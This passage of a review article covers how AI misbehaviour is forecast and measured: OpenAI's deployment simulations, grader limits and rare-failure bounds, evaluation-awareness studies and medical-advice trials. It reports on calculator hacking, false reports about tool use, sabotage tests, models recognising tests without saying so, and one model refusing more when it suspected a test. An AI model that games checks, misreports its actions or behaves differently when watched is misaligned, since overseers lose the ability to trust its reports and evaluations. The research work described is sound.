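| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
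| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false reports about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but that tripled too, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

A simpler test is to predict only whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI had Challenging Prompts results for nine categories of forbidden content, which gives 27 changes over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

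Three of the prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremism. No model had failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the prompts predicted no change each time. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the prompts seven times, a small difference for so few cases. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the prompts nine times, both little better than chance.

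Across all 20 behaviours and three releases, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weak evidence that the predictions are good, because some behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others and stay in roughly the same order from one release to the next, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate strongly. The published GPT-5.4 figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

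Repeating the last release's rates was the harder baseline to beat. To compare the two, Williams and colleagues scored each predicted rate p by how improbable it made the K flagged replies that they observed among N:

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

The simulation had a lower loss than a baseline that assumed nothing would change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the study found no overall gain. The average depends heavily on the most common behaviours. Leaving out false statements of fact would give the simulation the lower average loss, while leaving out false reports about tools would more than double the gap by which it trails the baseline.

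The simulation was more useful when rates had changed more. For eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. This was true for only three of the other nine. However, a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much.

The comparison with the Challenging Prompts is also less certain than a reader might assume from the 92% figure. When the team converted the prompts' results into predicted rates, the simulation was more accurate in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But they had corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the real rates, so they do not treat this result as confirmation. The same test gave p = 0.13 with the forecasts registered before release.

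### Changed prompts and an unfaithful environment

A forecast can be wrong because users' prompts have changed since the last release, or because the simulation runs the model differently from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations after release. Write r(5.4) for its real rate of some behaviour, r(5.4→5.4) for its rate when it regenerates replies in its own conversations, and r(5.4→5.2) for its rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast. Then

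r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first factor on the right is the effect of changed prompts, because the two rates it compares come from the same model and the same simulation. The second is the effect of the environment, because its two rates come from the same model and the same kind of conversation, and only the way of running the model differs. The two effects can partly cancel. For example, if the rate were 40 per 100,000 in use, 20 in simulation on the model's own conversations and 30 in simulation on the old ones, the factors would be 1.5 and 0.5. The forecast would be 25% too low, although the environment alone would halve the rate.

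The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If it had matched the real product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and that of the live product, which they say they have since fixed. The prompts probably mattered less because ChatGPT's users wanted much the same things from one release to the next. The researchers warn that this may not hold when a new model gains very different abilities.

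However, both prompts and OpenAI's standing instructions to the model change within a release. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more within a release than between consecutive releases. The team sampled conversations from a long period and now thinks using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

A faithful environment is hardest to build for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. The simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only copies of network services. A GPT-5.4 judge compared one real and one simulated continuation of the same session.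 When the simulator had none of these aids, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. When it had all of them, the rate was 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. The simulator was also GPT-5.4, and the team had tuned it against this judge, so a different judge might detect more of the simulations.

A simulation may catch faults even if it can't forecast rates. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, runs batches of 100 simulated customer conversations in under ten minutes. The simulations have exposed failed tool calls and a faulty server setting before they reached any customers. The bank still bases its release decisions on results with real customers.

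### The developer's own data and graders

OpenAI supplied the model, the conversations and the graders for its study. The study left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software. The ChatGPT forecasts therefore don't cover a law firm that uploads contracts or an app built on the model.

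The same grader produces both the forecast and the rate used to check it. If it misses half of all harassment, both rates will be half what they should be, and comparing them won't reveal the error. The same problem arose when the pulse oximeter supplied both the input and the label. For dishonest behaviour, the graders also read the model's written reasoning, so they work only while that reasoning is candid.

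Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. Williams and colleagues regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these chats with each of three models. The resulting forecasts of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more. That is better than chance and may be enough for a rough comparison between companies' models, although the researchers checked it only on OpenAI's. Hiding the models' reasoning from the graders, as an outsider would have to, raised the average error for dishonest behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance.

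### Rare failures and the rule of three

A simulation may find no examples of a serious failure. If the failure has a true rate of p per conversation, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three gives an upper 95% bound of 3/100,000, or 0.003%, on the failure rate when 100,000 samples contain no failures. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations would have about 300 failures. Developers would need 30 million samples without a failure to lower the bound to one in ten million.

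The rule assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only 60% of them, the bound for 100,000 samples rises to 0.005%. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 also produces ten false alarms per 100,000, which is more than the measured rate of several behaviours in OpenAI's study.

Williams and colleagues also arrive at a threshold of about 0.003%, for new kinds of misbehaviour, but by a different calculation. They had about 700,000 conversations and assumed that their search would detect a new behaviour once it had occurred ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new behaviours. The search found no new behaviours in GPT-5.4. In a retrospective test it found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, but that is only one fairly common fault, so the result is weak evidence about how well the search would find others.

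Sampling more heavily where failures are likely can lower the upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose a failure can occur only in conversations about weapons, which make up 1% of use. If 100,000 weapons conversations contain no failures, the bound is 0.003% for weapons conversations and 0.00003% for all conversations. This calculation depends on knowing where the failure can occur. Old conversations are an incomplete guide to that, because they can't include requests that people will make only once a model can fulfil them.

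### Measuring recognition of a test

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in two main ways. They count how often a model's answers or written reasoning mention, unprompted, that it may be in a test, or they ask the model directly whether a session is a test.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. They used an open-source program called Petri, in which a second language model plays the user and invents the tools' responses. They added a more realistic imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

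A model might recognise such a test from the task, such as an unusually sensitive request, or from the environment, such as a fake-looking tool response. Souly and colleagues compared three sets of sessions to distinguish these two causes.

| Task | Environment | Cues that could reveal a test |
|---|---|---|
| Staff members' ordinary coding work | Real | None |
| The same kinds of work | Simulated | Environment |
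| Research with a chance of sabotage | Simulated | Task and environment |

In the prompted test, Claude models saw two sessions and had to say which was more likely to be a test. When both contained ordinary work, most models did worse than chance and the best was right 62% of the time, so the simulated environment contained few clues that it was a test. The models identified the sabotage sessions as tests much more reliably, and their explanations often mentioned how sensitive the situation was.

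Without prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of sessions when it reasoned in writing first and 26.5% when it didn't. The corresponding rates for an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 were 17.1% and 12.7%. These figures include passing mentions, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute couldn't read its reasoning.

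Souly and colleagues found no confirmed case of sabotage, but the models could often distinguish the sabotage tests from ordinary work when asked, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would behave in a real laboratory. The cues in the tasks may be hard to remove, because few people yet give models such sensitive work.

Deployment simulation avoids most task cues by using tasks that users have already brought. When GPT-5.2 regenerated replies in its own conversations, all three of OpenAI's measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it mentioned a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use, even though the switch between models could have seemed unusual. The method can't show what a model would do in a dangerous situation that no user has yet put it in.

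### More realistic tests

Researchers have tried to make simulated tests more convincing. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) have a copy of the tested model criticise each message or tool response before the test uses it. The testing program revises several candidates, and the copy picks the one that looks most like real use. They measure the result by the realism win rate, which is how often the tested model ranks a test session as more realistic than a real one. A rate of 50% would mean that the model couldn't tell them apart.

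| Model tested | Realism win rate, ordinary Petri | After criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

All four models still recognised most of the tests. The real sessions in this comparison were ordinary chats, so the models may have identified many tests from the task. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore recreated 50 real coding sessions, starting each from the user's first message. They tried the revision method and a second technique, which runs the model inside the coding software its users have. Neither technique alone raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. These newer models could apparently recognise the environment even when the task was real, which the earlier Claude models in the institute's study mostly couldn't. The two studies used different sessions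 and prompts, so improvements in the models may not fully explain this difference.

Revising a test to make it more realistic can move it away from the situation it was meant to create. For GPT-5.5, a score for how well the test kept to its purpose fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The improvement in realism may also be partly an artefact, since the tested model both chose the messages and judged the finished sessions.

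### Awareness that a model does not state

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions gives a lower bound on awareness. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that asking the model directly gives something nearer an upper bound, since a model may be able to spot a test when asked but never have considered the question during the test. The two measures can differ widely. GPT-5.5 almost never mentioned being tested, yet it ranked ordinary Petri sessions as less realistic than real ones 99% of the time.

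Developers sometimes report that a new model mentions tests less often than its predecessor. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that this drop could mean either that the model recognises fewer tests or that it has stopped mentioning them. Researchers might find unstated awareness in a model's internal activity, but to check such a method they need to know whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test. Asking the model changes the prompt, and a prompt can come from a test without the model recognising it as one.

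To get around this, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a marker to its final answer whenever it recognises a test, without showing any sign of this in its reasoning. How often the marker appeared depended heavily on whether the instructions described the situation as a test, which suggests that the marker mostly reflects whether the model recognises one. Other researchers can try their detection methods on this model, but a method that detects a deliberately trained habit may still miss awareness that arose in ordinary training.

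It is also unclear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff studied open models that write out their reasoning, and found that stating awareness of a test had little causal effect on how the models behaved in benchmarks. Aranguri and Bloom found that such awareness made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests in a safety test. In another experiment, researchers trained models on documents describing how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer without mentioning a test, so even a complete count of mentions would have missed the effect.

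### Medical advice from models alone and with users

Testers can also misjudge what users will do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read up to two of ten case descriptions, written as if the participant were the patient, and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Participants also named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

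The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. They also gave the full descriptions directly to the models, and repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
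| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13).

Transcripts show where information got lost. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, well below their rate when given the full description. Users then often failed to pick it out. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were right, and users named 1.33, of which 38.7% were right. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the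 advice. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so someone who named one condition had fewer chances of a match than a model that named several. The number of answers can't explain the lower scores for choosing a level of care, where everyone gave only one.

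Neither benchmark questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for a trial, would have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients came closer to the users' results on average, but their success at naming the right condition in a given case was unrelated to people's. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

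The participants were not ill, and worry or pain might change how people use a model. The models date from 2024. Newer ones would probably do better on their own, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people using them would do better too.

By contrast, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which a language model improved students' diagnoses. Staff made sure the model received all the case information, and everyone used a standard prompt. This removed one of the steps at which the public had lost information. Medical students are probably also better than the public at judging a model's suggestions. The trial used only three cases and students from one institution.

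### Assumptions behind healthcare benchmarks

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) use the trial by Bean and colleagues to ask how much of such a gap a better benchmark could close. They distinguish task assumptions, which are about the conversation, from outcome assumptions, which are about what happens afterwards. One task assumption is that patients describe their symptoms as a doctor would. Researchers can test assumptions of this kind by collecting real conversations. Testing outcome assumptions, for example that patients follow the advice, requires data on people's decisions or health.

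They write the difference between performance in use, R_D, and on the benchmark, R_B, as a sum of contributions from each assumption a:

R_D − R_B = Σ Γₐ.

To estimate the contributions, they relaxed one assumption at a time for the task of naming a relevant condition.

| Conditions | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' full description, one message | 95% | |
| Patients' own words, one message | 83% | −12 |
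| Patients' own words, whole conversation | 64% | −19 |
| Patients give the final answer | 34% | −30 |

The first two changes add up to 31 points, about half the gap. Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close only that half, and that the rest requires studies of real users. The exact division is uncertain because each contribution depends on the order in which researchers relax the assumptions. The last contribution is whatever remains of the gap, so it includes any error in the others. The figures also come from a single trial.

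In another trial that they cite, by Abaluck and colleagues, an outcome assumption failed on its own, because health workers' opinion of their notes was a poor proxy for the quality of their decisions. The workers preferred the notes they had written with a model's help, but the model did not make them better at deciding which patients needed a test for conditions such as malaria.

Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark makers publish a card stating who wrote the questions, whether the questions contain all the necessary information, whether the test allows a conversation, who makes the final decision and what outcome counts. A hospital would compare the card with its own plans, test the task assumptions on a sample of real conversations, and then test the most important outcome assumptions in a study with users. Nobody has yet shown that such cards improve decisions.

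Repeating a trial with users for each new model could cost less than running the first one. Bean and colleagues paid their 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. The doctors' and researchers' time would have cost more, but a later trial could reuse the ten cases and the marking scheme.
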